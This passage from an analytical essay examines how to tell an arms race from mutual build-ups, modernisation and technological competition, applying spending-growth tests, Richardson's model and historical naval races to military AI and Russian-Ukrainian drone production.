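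Japan meets Diehl's threshold of 8 per cent growth and China does not, whether the threshold applies to every year or to the three-year average. SIPRI may have revised the 2023 figures, which are the oldest, but that can't change the result. According to SIPRI, China's 7.4 per cent rise in 2025 was its largest in a decade, so no three-year average in that time could have reached 8 per cent. Japan's average would have been almost 10 per cent even if its spending had not grown at all in 2023.

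Horn's test gives a different result, at least in a rough version that uses 2016 to 2022 as the baseline. Between 2016 and 2025, Japan's spending rose by 61 per cent and China's by 62 per cent. Without the last three years, average growth was about 1.5 per cent a year for Japan and 5 per cent for China, so both countries' spending has grown faster since 2022. China's growth rate also increased in each of those three years. Japan's growth rate peaked in 2024, so its spending was accelerating when 2022–25 is compared with the years before, but not when 2025 is compared with 2024.

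The result for China also depends on how far back the baseline goes. China's military spending often grew by more than 10 per cent a year in the 2000s, so its recent growth would look unremarkable against a baseline that included those years. Japan's result does not depend on the baseline in this way, because its spending stayed close to 5 trillion yen from the 2000s until the early 2020s.

Buzan's measure, military spending as a share of the economy, separates Japan and China most clearly. Japan's share rose by more than half over the decade, while China's was the same at the end as at the start.

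The tests give different results because they define normal growth differently. Wallace and Diehl apply one standard to every state, while Horn compares each state with its own past growth. A state whose military spending has grown quickly for decades needs only a small acceleration to reach 8 per cent growth, but a very large one to look unusual against its own record. None of the tests accounts for the absolute size of an increase. China's increase in 2025 was worth about $23 billion, more than a third of Japan's entire military budget of $62.2 billion.

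The figures for China are estimates and could be wrong. The Military Balance's *Global Defence Spending* (2025), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, put the real growth of China's defence budget in 2024 at 7.4 per cent, slightly above SIPRI's 7.0 but still below Diehl's threshold. To average 8 per cent over the three years, China's spending would have had to grow more than one percentage point a year faster than SIPRI estimates. That could have happened if spending hidden from the estimates was rising quickly.

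The pattern is best described as a rapid Japanese build-up alongside fast but fairly steady Chinese growth. It falls short of a mutual military build-up by Wallace's and Diehl's standards, but comes close to one by Horn's. Both sides could still be building up one kind of weapon, such as long-range missiles, without it showing in total spending.

### How often build-ups occur, and when they mean nothing

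Under the strict yearly version of Diehl's test, mutual build-ups are uncommon even between rivals. Only 95 of the 2,324 confrontations in *mmb_war*, about 4 per cent, came after a mutual build-up had started. An analyst with no other information should therefore expect not to find one.

Growth tests can also give absurd results when applied to every pair of states. Suppose Britain and Benin, a small West African country with no military quarrel with Britain, both raised their military spending by 8 per cent a year for three years. They would pass Diehl's test, but nobody would call this an arms race. When researchers test thousands of pairs over many years, some unrelated countries will increase their military effort at the same time by chance. This is more likely with small armed forces, because buying a few vehicles or recruiting one more battalion can raise their spending by more than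 8 per cent.

Germany and Poland both pass Diehl's test, even though they are NATO allies. Germany's military spending grew by more than 10 per cent in each of the three years to 2025. Poland's grew by 31 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025, enough to pass on average whatever its growth in 2023. SIPRI attributes the increase across Europe mainly to the war between Russia and Ukraine and to doubts about American protection.

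Requiring the two states to be rivals excludes both of these cases, which is one reason to establish rivalry before looking at the budgets. It doesn't exclude coincidences between rivals, such as two hostile neighbours replacing worn-out tanks in the same years.

Fixed thresholds also work badly when most of the world is arming. Outside the United States, world military spending rose by 9.2 per cent in 2025, so a state whose spending grew by 8 per cent was slightly below average. One solution is to subtract the growth in the rest of the region's spending, leaving all the states under study out of the regional figure. Spending in Asia and Oceania rose by 8.1 per cent in 2025, for instance, but China accounted for about half of the total, so a regional figure that included China would largely reflect its own spending.

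A relative test fails when every state in a region is racing, because none of them will stand out. The analyst should therefore use both an absolute threshold and a comparison with other states, and look more closely at any pair of states that passes only one of the two tests.

### Applying growth tests to military AI

In 2021 Scharre used Wallace's definition to argue that there was no arms race in AI. He accepted that the United States and China met several of its conditions, as rivals with roughly comparable capabilities, but thought they did not meet the one on spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Department of Defense had about $5 billion for AI-related research and development in the 2020 financial year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre called the estimate crude but considered the amount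 far too small for an arms race.

Military AI budgets have grown, so the figure is out of date, but the reasoning is still worth examining because people continue to use it. Scharre was right that AI was not driving American military spending. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent in a single year, AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to $75 billion.

AI's 0.7 per cent share of spending in 2020 was too small for even a frantic AI race to cause abnormal growth in the whole budget, so the absence of such growth is weak evidence that no race was under way. Wallace's test also concerns how quickly spending changes over several years, and a share from a single year does not show how fast AI spending was growing. The figure covers only one country, and an arms race needs at least two.

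#### Growth from a small base

If the tests are applied to the AI budget alone, almost every state will seem to be racing, because any new technology starts close to zero and high percentage growth is normal in its early years. If the American AI budget had risen from $5 billion to $10 billion, it would have grown by 100 per cent, ten times Wallace's threshold, while the whole defence budget grew by 0.7 per cent. A ministry that spends $1 million on AI one year and $4 million the next has increased its AI budget by 300 per cent for the price of a few armoured vehicles. Some of the growth may also come from officials relabelling existing software projects as AI.

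The analyst can reduce the problem by giving the increase in money as well as in per cent, and by deciding in advance how large a programme must be before its growth counts, for example 1 per cent of the state's equipment spending. The most useful check is to compare the rivals with similar states that have no rival. If two hostile states triple their AI budgets while Brazil and New Zealand do the same, the most likely explanation is that the technology is spreading.

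#### A race in one class of weapon

A race in one class of weapon may not show up in total military spending. For example, two rivals might each spend $100 billion a year on their armed forces, including $1 billion on armed drones. If both double their drone spending every year for three years, to $8 billion, and keep all other spending the same, their total budgets rise to $107 billion. That is growth of about 2.3 per cent a year, which is below Wallace's normal rate, so anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that both countries were unusually restrained.

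Russia's military spending grew by 5.9 per cent in 2025, the slowest rate since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia had by then turned to buying cheap weapons in large numbers and was rapidly expanding its use of drones. Slower growth in total spending was therefore compatible with a faster build-up of one kind of weapon.

The tests work better on a named class of weapon, and on the number delivered as well as the money spent. The analyst has to choose the class before looking at the data, because someone who searches through fifty kinds of equipment will probably find one or two that surged in both countries by chance. Checking what happened to older weapons also helps. SIPRI notes that drones partly made up for Russia's earlier losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. Such replacement makes growth in drones weaker evidence of a growing overall effort,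 though it doesn't rule out a race in quality.

Counting personnel is even less reliable. Diehl's test can be met by growth in personnel instead of spending, but a state that automates may need fewer soldiers. South Korea's armed forces shrank by a fifth in six years while the government was planning a huge expansion in drones. Nioutsikos and colleagues use spending per soldier as a rough guide to quality, which suits an automated force better but can also mislead. If South Korea's budget had stayed the same as its forces shrank, spending per soldier would have risen by 25 per cent without any improvement in equipment.

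#### Improvements in software

Software is the hardest case for this test because it can add military power with little extra spending and no new weapons. Suppose an army has 10,000 attack drones and enemy jamming stops four out of five of them. An update that lets the drones steer themselves over the last kilometre might raise the number that get through from 2,000 to 4,000. Without the update, the army would need another 10,000 drones to get the same result. If its own engineers wrote the update, the cost might be a few salaries, and neither the budget nor the inventory would show abnormal growth.

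To detect this, an analyst needs measures of performance, such as the share of drones that reach their targets despite jamming, the number that one operator can control, or the time between spotting a target and striking it. Armed forces seldom publish such figures, although they sometimes come to light during wars. Nobody has established how fast military software normally improves, so there is also no baseline equivalent to Wallace's 4 to 5 per cent.

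Civilian software offers a rough baseline for how fast military AI would normally improve. Commercial AI is improving so quickly that an army could make large gains just by installing each new version. If two rivals' military drones get better at recognising objects only as fast as civilian drones do, the improvement probably comes from general technological progress. If they improve much faster, and mainly in abilities that civilians have little use for, such as flying through jamming, there is a stronger case that the two states are making an abnormal military effort.

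## Testing whether states are reacting to each other

An analyst needs evidence of reciprocity, meaning that each state's arming drives the other's, before calling two rivals' abnormally fast arming an arms race. The best-known account of reciprocity is a mathematical model about a century old. It has explained real military budgets poorly, but it is the clearest way to see what reciprocity is and why budgets alone rarely reveal it.

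### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts how Richardson began to write the causes of war as equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The arms race model has two equations, one for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms have the following meanings:

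- x and y are the levels of arms of country A and country B. They could stand for spending, warships or anything else the analyst can count.
- dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time.
- k is the strength of A's reaction to B's arms, and l is the strength of B's reaction to A's.
- a and b are "fatigue", the drag that a country's existing arms place on further arming, mainly because they cost money.
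- g and h are "grievance", a constant push to arm that doesn't depend on how many arms the other side has. Richardson had hostility in mind, but any other steady pressure to arm has the same effect in the equations.

Suppose x and y are the two countries' annual military spending in billions of dollars, and time is measured in years. Both countries have a fatigue of 0.2 and a grievance of 10, and start with no military spending. The table gives each country's spending for three strengths of reaction.

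| Reaction (k and l) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 43 | 49 | Settles at 50 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 63 | 86 | Settles at 100 |
| 0.25 | 57 | 130 | 344 | Grows without limit |

With no reaction, each country's spending stops growing at 50, where fatigue (0.2 × 50 = 10) cancels grievance. With a reaction of 0.1, each country's spending pushes up the other's, which offsets half of the fatigue, so both settle at 100. With a reaction of 0.25, the push from the rival is stronger than the fatigue, so spending grows faster and faster. In general, spending grows without limit when the product of the two reaction coefficients, kl, is greater than the product of the two fatigue coefficients, ab. In the third case, kl is 0.0625 and ab is 0.04.

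Because the rule multiplies k by l, a one-sided reaction can never cause a runaway. If A reacts strongly to B (k = 0.25) while B ignores A (l = 0), B settles at 50 and A at 112.5. To identify an arms race, an analyst therefore needs to show that each state is reacting to the other.

Studying countries in pairs can also hide a runaway arms race. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when each pair is stable. For example, two countries with a reaction of 0.12 and a fatigue of 0.2 would settle at 125. If a third rival with the same reaction joins, each country's combined reaction to the other two is 0.24, which exceeds its fatigue, so all three arm without limit.

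Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in Richardson's model react automatically, without choosing how much to arm or whether to attack. Richardson had said much the same, describing the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Arming in step without reacting

In the case with no reaction, both countries have settled at $50 billion. A new technology, such as cheap autonomous drones, then reaches both at once and doubles the constant push on each from 10 to 20. Both countries' spending rises to about $59 billion after one year, $66 billion after two and $73 billion after three, on its way to $100 billion. This growth of 18, 13 and 9 per cent passes even the strict yearly version of Diehl's test for a mutual build-up, and the two countries' spending is perfectly correlated. But k and l are both zero, so each country would have spent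 the same if the other had not existed.

More careful statistics would not necessarily help. If both countries are given a reaction of 0.1 and their fatigue is raised from 0.2 to 0.3, their spending follows exactly the same path as before, because the extra fatigue cancels the reaction. An analyst who had only the spending figures could not tell the two situations apart. Economists call this an *identification problem*. Richardson ran into it when he took the rapid growth of the two European alliances' military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for the model. Smith points out that pressures inside each country, or a common response to a third country, could have produced the same growth.

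Researchers can get round this problem by looking for events that gave only one side a new reason to arm. If the constant push doubles in A alone and neither country reacts to the other, A's spending rises from 50 to 100 and B's stays at 50. If both have a reaction of 0.1, the same doubling raises B's spending from 100 to about 133, solely because A is spending more. Real events of this kind include a change of government, a new armaments law or a bankruptcy.

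Researchers have fitted equations like Richardson's to military budgets for decades, but Smith concludes that they have found little evidence of stable reactions. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend heavily on choices such as which exchange rate to use and how many years to allow for a response, so researchers can adjust these choices until they get the result they expect.

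These failures don't prove that states ignore each other. A government may respond only once, four years late and with a different weapon, and that response probably wouldn't show up in an equation with fixed reactions. According to the older studies of the nuclear contest, American and Soviet planners behaved rather like this. To find such reactions, the analyst has to look at decisions as well as totals.

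### What to look for

Buzan described action and reaction in terms of the type of response, its size, its timing, and how aware each side is of the pattern. Each of these features suggests evidence to look for.

| Feature | What the analyst asks | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Does the new weapon match the rival's, counter it, or have nothing to do with it? | Planning documents that set a target by the rival's forces or name a weapon to beat |
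| Size | How much does one state add when the other adds something? | Orders that a government enlarges, cuts or cancels after the rival changes its own |
| Timing | Did the programme begin before or after the rival's move? | Dates of the first design study, the first funding and the contract |
| Awareness | Do leaders know what the rival is doing, and expect it to answer them? | Budget justifications, intelligence reports and private letters |

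Timing is the quickest check. If a state funded a missile in 2018, it was not responding to one that its rival revealed in 2021, even if ministers now say it was. The relevant date is when the state first put money into the programme, which may be years before the public announcement. A programme that predates the rival's move can still become a response if the government then doubles the order.

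A state may also arm because it expects its rival to, in which case neither moves first. In Fearon's model, two states decide each year whether to build a weapon and whether to attack. If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's weapons to win, two weapons each is dangerous, because a state that secretly builds a third can win. At three each, a fourth weapon isn't enough. Both states therefore build every year until they have three each, and then stop. They arm at the same pace, each entirely because of the other. So when two programmes start together, their dates can't show whether the states are reacting to each other, and the analyst has to rely on planning documents.

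Budget justifications are the easiest evidence to find but also the easiest to fake, because a ministry that wants money will usually cite a threat. Cuts and cancellations are better evidence. Few ministries give up weapons just to impress others, so a state that cancels an order soon after its rival cancels one was probably reacting to its rival. A state that keeps its order may have had other reasons for it.

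### Britain and Germany

The naval race before the First World War is the clearest case of states reacting to each other, largely because a British minister explained his country's reactions to Parliament in numbers. On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, presented the year's naval budget. He disclosed that the Admiralty had been aiming for 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany (*Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates).

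German law provided for two new ships a year for six years, 12 in all. Churchill planned for Britain to build four and three in alternate years, 21 in all. Britain would add four ships if Germany added two to its programme, and six if Germany added three. Germany was likely to start three large ships in 1913, and Britain would then need five, but Churchill offered to build none that year if Germany built none. He said Britain would not ordinarily begin its ships until Germany had started its own.

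Churchill's speech covers all of Buzan's features. The type of response was the same class of ship, the size was two ships for each German one, the timing was just after Germany started building, and Churchill was plainly aware that each country was watching the other. The two-for-one ratio he announced is the value of k in Richardson's model.

Germany soon tested the pledge with a new navy law that added three battleships, two due to start within the next few years and the third at a date not yet fixed. On 22 July Churchill asked for another £990,000 and called the German law the "direct cause" of the request. Hansard's *Additional Number of Men and Boys* records that the British programme for the next five years rose from 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3 ships to 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The total rose from 17 to 21, so Britain added four ships in response to the two extra German ships with start dates.

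Much of the British reaction involved no new battleships. Churchill thought the main feature of the German law was that it would keep 25 battleships fully crewed instead of 17. Britain answered by bringing six battleships home from Gibraltar and two from the Mediterranean, and by using their crews to put eight more powerful ships on full readiness. Someone who counted only new ships would have missed this. The request also included money for submarines and aircraft, which Germany was buying too, and £35,000 for dockyard wages, which Churchill admitted had nothing to do with naval developments abroad.

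Calling this an arms race also requires evidence that Germany was reacting to Britain. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, notes that the Kaiser and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, stated in secret documents, though not in public, that they aimed to challenge British sea power. Tirpitz wanted two large ships for every three British ones, according to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. After Britain introduced the dreadnought, Germany added ships of the new type to its own programme in 1906, at three a year, and raised the rate to four in 1908. German planners set their target by the British fleet and copied its most important new ship, although they did not respond to each British budget as Churchill responded to German laws.

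The two countries also differed in fatigue. Britain raised new taxes to pay for its ships, while Germany found it increasingly hard to do so. By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction and Germany had 26. Bönker argues that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, although German naval leaders were slow to admit it.

Some historians doubt that Britain was reacting to Germany at all. As Seligmann describes their view, the Admiralty worried mainly about French and Russian cruisers that could attack British trade, and used public alarm about Germany only to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann's reply is convincing for the later years. Japan had destroyed the Russian fleet in 1904–5. Where a state keeps its weapons is also strong evidence of whom it expects to fight, and all 32 modern battleships that Britain had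 ordered by August 1914 were stationed in the North Sea, facing Germany.

The doubters have a better case for the earlier years. British naval intelligence was reporting on the German fleet from the start of the century, but Bönker finds that other concerns, including fear of France and Russia, drove British building until well after 1906. Germany became a primary factor only after its naval laws of 1906 and 1908, so the British knew what Germany was doing for several years before they built in response. Hammond dated the race from 1902, but 1908 is a safer starting date if both sides have to be reacting.

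Churchill's offer of a year without building is weaker evidence than the increases, because Germany never took it up and Bönker regards later talk of a "naval holiday" as propaganda. Britain also sometimes reacted to German ships that did not exist. In March 1909 the then First Lord warned that Germany was building ahead of schedule and might have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 instead of 13, according to a letter in The Spectator (1909). The scare led to a huge British building programme. In 1912 Churchill explained that a statement by his predecessor about the German rate of building had referred to the potential rate, not the actual one (Hansard, 1912). British orders should be compared with what the British believed at the time, because they look strangely large when compared only with the ships Germany built.

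### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey have been rivals for most of two centuries, and researchers have studied their military spending closely but found limited evidence of an arms race. One review of a decade of work based on Richardson's model found signs of an arms race from 1960 to the mid-1980s and some evidence that Greece was reacting to Turkish spending, but little else. In an arms race, Turkey would also have to be reacting to Greece. Among researchers who looked for mutual build-ups before military disputes, some found one in 1975–1978 and others found none.

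Nioutsikos and colleagues propose to address this problem in two stages. The first is their growth test, which compares each state with its own average for that phase of the rivalry. They apply it to blocks of three or five years and count a block as a mutual build-up if both states were above their averages in most of its years. Historians have not yet carried out the second stage, a search for motives.

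Between 1866 and 1924, the rivalry was severe and the two sides fought three wars, but total spending shows only one mutual build-up, in 1910–1913. Only two of the period's 14 military disputes began during that build-up or soon afterwards. Spending per soldier shows hardly any build-up. If the test counts any growth instead of only above-average growth, three clusters of build-ups appear, but Nioutsikos and colleagues give that version no weight as an explanation. They suspect that both states had too many other enemies and financial crises for their spending to rise at the same time.

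Greece and Turkey had no military disputes with each other from 1930 to 1956, yet both built up their militaries during that period. Nioutsikos and colleagues attribute these build-ups to the approach of the Second World War and the early Cold War. This is an example of two neighbours arming at the same time because of events that affected them both.

The 1910–1913 build-up is the obvious case for trying the second stage because it overlaps with a battleship contest.

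| Date | Buyer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Greece | The armoured cruiser *Georgios Averof* |
| August 1910 | Ottoman Empire | Two old German battleships |
| June 1911 | Ottoman Empire | The dreadnought *Reşadiye*, from Britain |
| July 1912 | Greece | The dreadnought *Salamis*, from Germany |
| December 1913 | Ottoman Empire | A dreadnought under construction in Britain, originally for Brazil |
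| 1914 | Greece | A second dreadnought, from France, and two old American battleships |

The order of events suggests that Greece and the Ottoman Empire were reacting to each other, and other evidence supports this. In early 1912 the Greek navy set up a committee to choose a ship that could counter the *Reşadiye*. Nioutsikos and colleagues point out that Greece's large warships were strategically useful only against the Ottomans, since they could do little against Bulgaria, Greece's other main rival in the region. On the Ottoman side, supporters of the navy presented the *Reşadiye*, launched in 1913, as the key to regaining the Aegean islands that Greece had just captured. Aksakal's *1914* (2009) describes the Ottoman Empire as on the brink of war with Greece from September 1913 to August 1914.

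Defeat in the First Balkan War can explain only the second of the two Ottoman dreadnoughts, although Nioutsikos and colleagues say it prompted the Ottomans to acquire both. The war began in October 1912, and *'Our Dear Reşadiye'* (Conlin, 2021) shows from the archives of banks and of the shipbuilder, Vickers, that the *Reşadiye* was already on order in June 1911. Conlin traces the race to the Greek cruiser of 1909, which fits the dates better. Even so, the first order may have owed as much to modernisation as to rivalry with Greece. The Ottoman fleet was badly run down, a new government had come to power in 1908, and Vickers was eager to sell and helped to arrange the credit.

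A state may also enlarge an order for reasons other than a rival's build-up. In December 1912 Greece increased the planned size of the *Salamis* from 13,500 tons to 19,500. Greek officers had just learned from fighting at sea how useful a larger ship would be, so the increase was not necessarily a reply to the Ottoman dreadnought. The head of the British naval mission in Athens gave another explanation. He said the German shipyard had won the contract with a cheap, unseaworthy design and then pressed for a more expensive one.

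Military spending figures capture very little of this. The *Reşadiye* cost £1.8 million, or £2.9 million with interest, and the Ottomans financed it with loans. They had paid only 36 per cent of the total when Britain seized the ship in 1914. Conlin finds that public donations contributed next to nothing, though many Ottomans believed they had paid for the ship. Ship counts would capture no more, since neither navy ever received any of the four dreadnoughts. The contest from 1911 to 1914 was probably a short arms race, even though most of the arms were never delivered.

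### Why the test is harder for military AI

Historians settled these questions using contracts, cabinet papers and speeches, most of them decades old. Analysts of military AI have much less evidence.

Secrecy affects the rivals as well as the analyst. Churchill would not tell Parliament how many submarines he was ordering, because people could have worked out the type from the number and the cost. He could not hide battleships, which stood in shipyards for two or three years. A state can keep a targeting program on a few servers, so its rival has to guess. A wrong guess can cause a reaction as real as Britain's in 1909. The analyst should collect what each government believed about the other, including estimates that later proved wrong.

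*Unlike responses*, in which a state answers a rival's weapon with a different kind of measure, are also more common. A state may respond to a rival's drone swarm with jammers, cheap interceptors or decoys, or by dispersing its fuel depots, so a comparison of drone numbers would show no reaction. But an analyst who accepts any purchase as a possible response will always find one, so it is best to write down beforehand which responses would make military sense and how soon they could appear.

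The timing and size tests both fail for software changes that outsiders can't see. Britain and Germany made their main decisions once a year in public budgets, so historians can put them in order, but two armies might each change their drones' software several times between budgets. The best clue is often the problem that an update solves. If one army starts jamming a radio band and the other's drones stop using that band three weeks later, the reaction is clear even without a document. Evidence like this usually comes from captured equipment or from soldiers, so it is much easier to get in wartime.

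Officials have long cited rivals to win funds, as the argument over the Admiralty shows, but with AI, outsiders can seldom check the threat. It helps to check whether the ministry asked for the same programme before the rival's move and gave a different reason, and whether internal papers, which are not meant to persuade a legislature, give the same reason as the public request. A commitment that depends on the rival's behaviour, like Churchill's promise of two ships for one, is better evidence than any number of warnings, because anyone can check whether the government kept it.

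It is harder to tell whether states are reacting to each other when a technology is spreading generally. "All the world is building navies," Churchill said in the speech that set out his plans for Germany. The Anglo-German race still stands out from that general growth because the two governments tied their programmes to each other. To identify a race in AI, an analyst needs to find a similar link between states' programmes.

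South Korea's drone plan has several possible causes besides North Korea. Evidence that the plan is a reaction to the North would include a target based on the number of North Korean drones, an order that grew after a specific North Korean test, or a design requirement to defeat a particular North Korean air-defence system. This would show only that the South is reacting. The analyst would also need evidence that the North changed its own programme because of the South's drones, which is hard to find because North Korea publishes very little about its military plans.

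## Combining the measures, with Russia and Ukraine as an example

Evidence about military AI is usually patchy, so analysts are tempted to rely on whichever measure they have. Any of the common measures can suggest a race that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

| Measure | How it can wrongly signal a race | How it can miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Spending growth | Germany and Poland are both arming fast, but they are allies | Two rivals can double their drone spending every year while their total budgets barely grow |
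| Technical lead | American and Chinese firms released similar reasoning models four months apart, but firms also compete for customers | Greece and the Ottoman Empire raced to buy dreadnoughts that neither could build |
| Fielded systems | An army may install thousands of sensors because it is short of sentries | A software update can double the number of drones that get through jamming without adding a single drone |
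| Official rhetoric | Hegseth used the phrase "the AI arms race" in a passage about making software parts easy to swap | The Kaiser and Tirpitz wrote of challenging British sea power only in secret documents |

These mistakes have different causes, so combining the measures helps. A government can keep quiet about a race and move the money to another budget, but it would have trouble hiding the drones as well. Combining helps less when two measures come from the same people. For example, a minister's speech about a rival and a budget request citing that rival amount to one piece of evidence.

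### Five questions

An analyst can classify what two states are doing by asking five questions. Each category has its own pattern of answers.

| Question | Technological competition | Military modernisation | Mutual military build-up | Arms race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the activity involve arms or a general technology? | General technology | Arms and other military equipment | Arms | Arms |
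| Is arming growing abnormally fast? | Not relevant | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Is it doing so on both sides? | Not relevant | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Is each side's arming largely a reaction to the other's? | Not relevant | No | Not yet known | Yes |
| Are the two states rivals? | Usually | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

The questions apply to one activity at a time, so the same two states can fit several columns at once. Two other patterns are possible. If only one side is arming abnormally fast, the pattern is a one-sided build-up. If two rivals react to each other while arming at an ordinary pace, "arms competition" is a better name.

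Once analysts know the motives behind a mutual build-up, they should reclassify it as either an arms race or two modernisation programmes that happen to coincide.

### Three invented pairs

Suppose there are three pairs of hostile neighbours. The table follows each pair for three years.

| | Avaria and Belmark | Corland and Dunmere | Estria and Fallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's yearly spending on armed drones | From $1 billion to $1.73 billion | From $1 billion to $1.73 billion | From $1 billion to $1.12 billion |
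| Average growth | 20% a year | 20% a year | 4% a year |
| Each state's yearly spending on civilian AI | Steady at $2 billion | Steady at $2 billion | From $2 billion to $8.2 billion |
| Planned drone fleets | Avaria goes from 4,000 to 6,000 and Belmark matches it five months later; Belmark then goes to 7,000 and Avaria matches that | Corland goes from 4,000 to 6,000; Dunmere keeps the target of 6,000 that it set four years earlier | 4,000 each, unchanged |
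| Main use of the drones | Both keep most of them on the shared border | Corland fights rebels far from Dunmere; Dunmere makes up for a 30% fall in recruits | Border patrols |
| Verdict | Arms race in armed drones | Two modernisation programmes | Technological competition and ordinary modernisation |

The first two pairs look identical on spending. An analyst with only the budgets could call each a mutual military build-up, but could not tell whether the two sides were reacting to each other. The fleet plans and the location of the drones show that Avaria and Belmark are, and that Corland and Dunmere are not.

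Nearly all of the increase in Estria and Fallow's AI spending went on civilian technology. They would still appear to be racing hardest if an analyst added military and civilian AI together, because their combined spending more than tripled while Avaria and Belmark's rose by only about a quarter.

### Requiring every condition or counting them

Under the table of five questions, a case must meet every condition to count as an arms race. An alternative is to call a case an arms race if it meets enough of the conditions, say four out of five. Gary Goertz contrasts these two ways of building a concept in *Social Science Concepts* (2006). In the classic approach, each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient. In the *family resemblance* approach, members of a category share many features, but no single feature is essential.

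The two rules give different results for Corland and Dunmere. The states are rivals and both are buying arms abnormally fast, but neither is reacting to the other, so they meet four of the five conditions. They are in an arms race if four conditions are enough, but not if all five are necessary.

Requiring every condition to be met gives a better answer here than counting how many are met. If Corland scrapped its drones, Dunmere would still want 6,000 drones because it is short of recruits. Counting also gives growth too much weight, because two of the five questions are about it. With a threshold of three, even Germany and Poland would be in an arms race with each other.

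The underlying issue is *substitutability*, or whether a strong result on one condition can make up for a weak result on another. Goertz and William Dixon wrote a chapter on this problem, which covers "weakest-link" measures that score a pair of states by the state with the lower value. Using the lower of two growth rates, instead of their product, is one such measure.

Under the strict rule, one bad measurement can rule out a real race. If a secretive state publishes no usable budget, for example, the analyst can't establish abnormal growth from spending. It is best to require that every condition be met but accept different kinds of evidence for each. Spending, deliveries and performance can all show abnormal growth, and any one of them may be enough. But evidence that the states are reacting to each other is always necessary.

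### How far a verdict reaches

Avaria and Belmark are racing in armed drones, but their tank fleets may be shrinking, and the race may end when one of them runs out of money. The finding that they are racing therefore applies only to armed drones in those three years.

A verdict should also include a level of confidence. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a pair meets each of the five conditions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the pair meets all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. That chance rises towards 90 per cent if the errors tend to occur together, for instance because every answer depends on the same leaked document, and falls to 50 per cent if they never do. The chance that the pair meets all five conditions can't be higher than the chance that it meets the least certain one, so the analyst should name that condition.

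The analyst should also decide beforehand what would change the label. For example, if Belmark froze its fleet for two years while Avaria kept expanding its own, the label should change to a one-sided build-up.

### Russia and Ukraine: production since 2022

The most common weapon in the war between Russia and Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that an operator steers into a target by watching its camera feed. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that each drone costs $300 to $400 and that Ukraine made about 3,000 to 5,000 in 2022 and about three million in 2025.

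The later figures are more informative than the early ones, which started from almost nothing. The annual totals for Ukraine cover drones of all types and come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

| Year | Ukraine, all drones | Russia, FPV drones (Ukrainian estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | No comparable figure |
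| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | 7.3 million planned |

Ukraine's drone output grew by 175 per cent in 2024 and by at least 80 per cent in 2025. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The spread of drone technology can't explain growth on this scale by itself. Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg estimate that the United States, which is far richer but is not fighting this war, makes about 100,000 combat drones a year.

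The figure for Russia's 2026 plan comes from Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. Ukraine's General Staff said the plan was three million higher than the year before, which gives the figure for 2025. TechRadar attributes a much lower estimate, 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, to Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine was asking its partners for money and weapons at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the size of the threat.

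The growth rate is more certain than the total. Russia's statistics agency recorded average growth of 68 per cent in the output of drones and related systems in 2025, and 117 per cent in April 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Ukrainian News. The two governments have opposite reasons to exaggerate, yet both describe very rapid growth. Output of Russian tanks and other armoured vehicles, by contrast, was approaching the limits of the factories' capacity, so a verdict about drones would be weak evidence about tanks.

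Long-range attack drones should also be judged separately. Russia was making about 30,000 a year and planned to double that in 2026, according to New York Times figures cited in Petriv's *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually, Plans to Double Output*. Ukraine has drones that can reach oil refineries deep inside Russia, but without comparable production figures an analyst can't say that both sides pass the growth test.

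Headlines about drone production can misstate the figures they report. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its purchasing agency had ordered 300 per cent more drones than in the whole of 2025. Over recent months, orders were 5.5 times as high as in the same period a year earlier. For FPV drones alone, orders were 54 per cent above the 2025 total and deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high, according to h.ua's *Міноборони* ("Defence ministry", 2026). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) covered the same announcement, but a rise to 3.7 times is an increase of 270 per cent, and the figure was for FPV deliveries, not drone production.

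### Jamming, fibre-optic cable and onboard guidance

The best evidence that Russia and Ukraine are reacting to each other comes from the design of their drones. An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Russia placed thousands of jammers along the front, and by one estimate jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of both sides' drones in 2024, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

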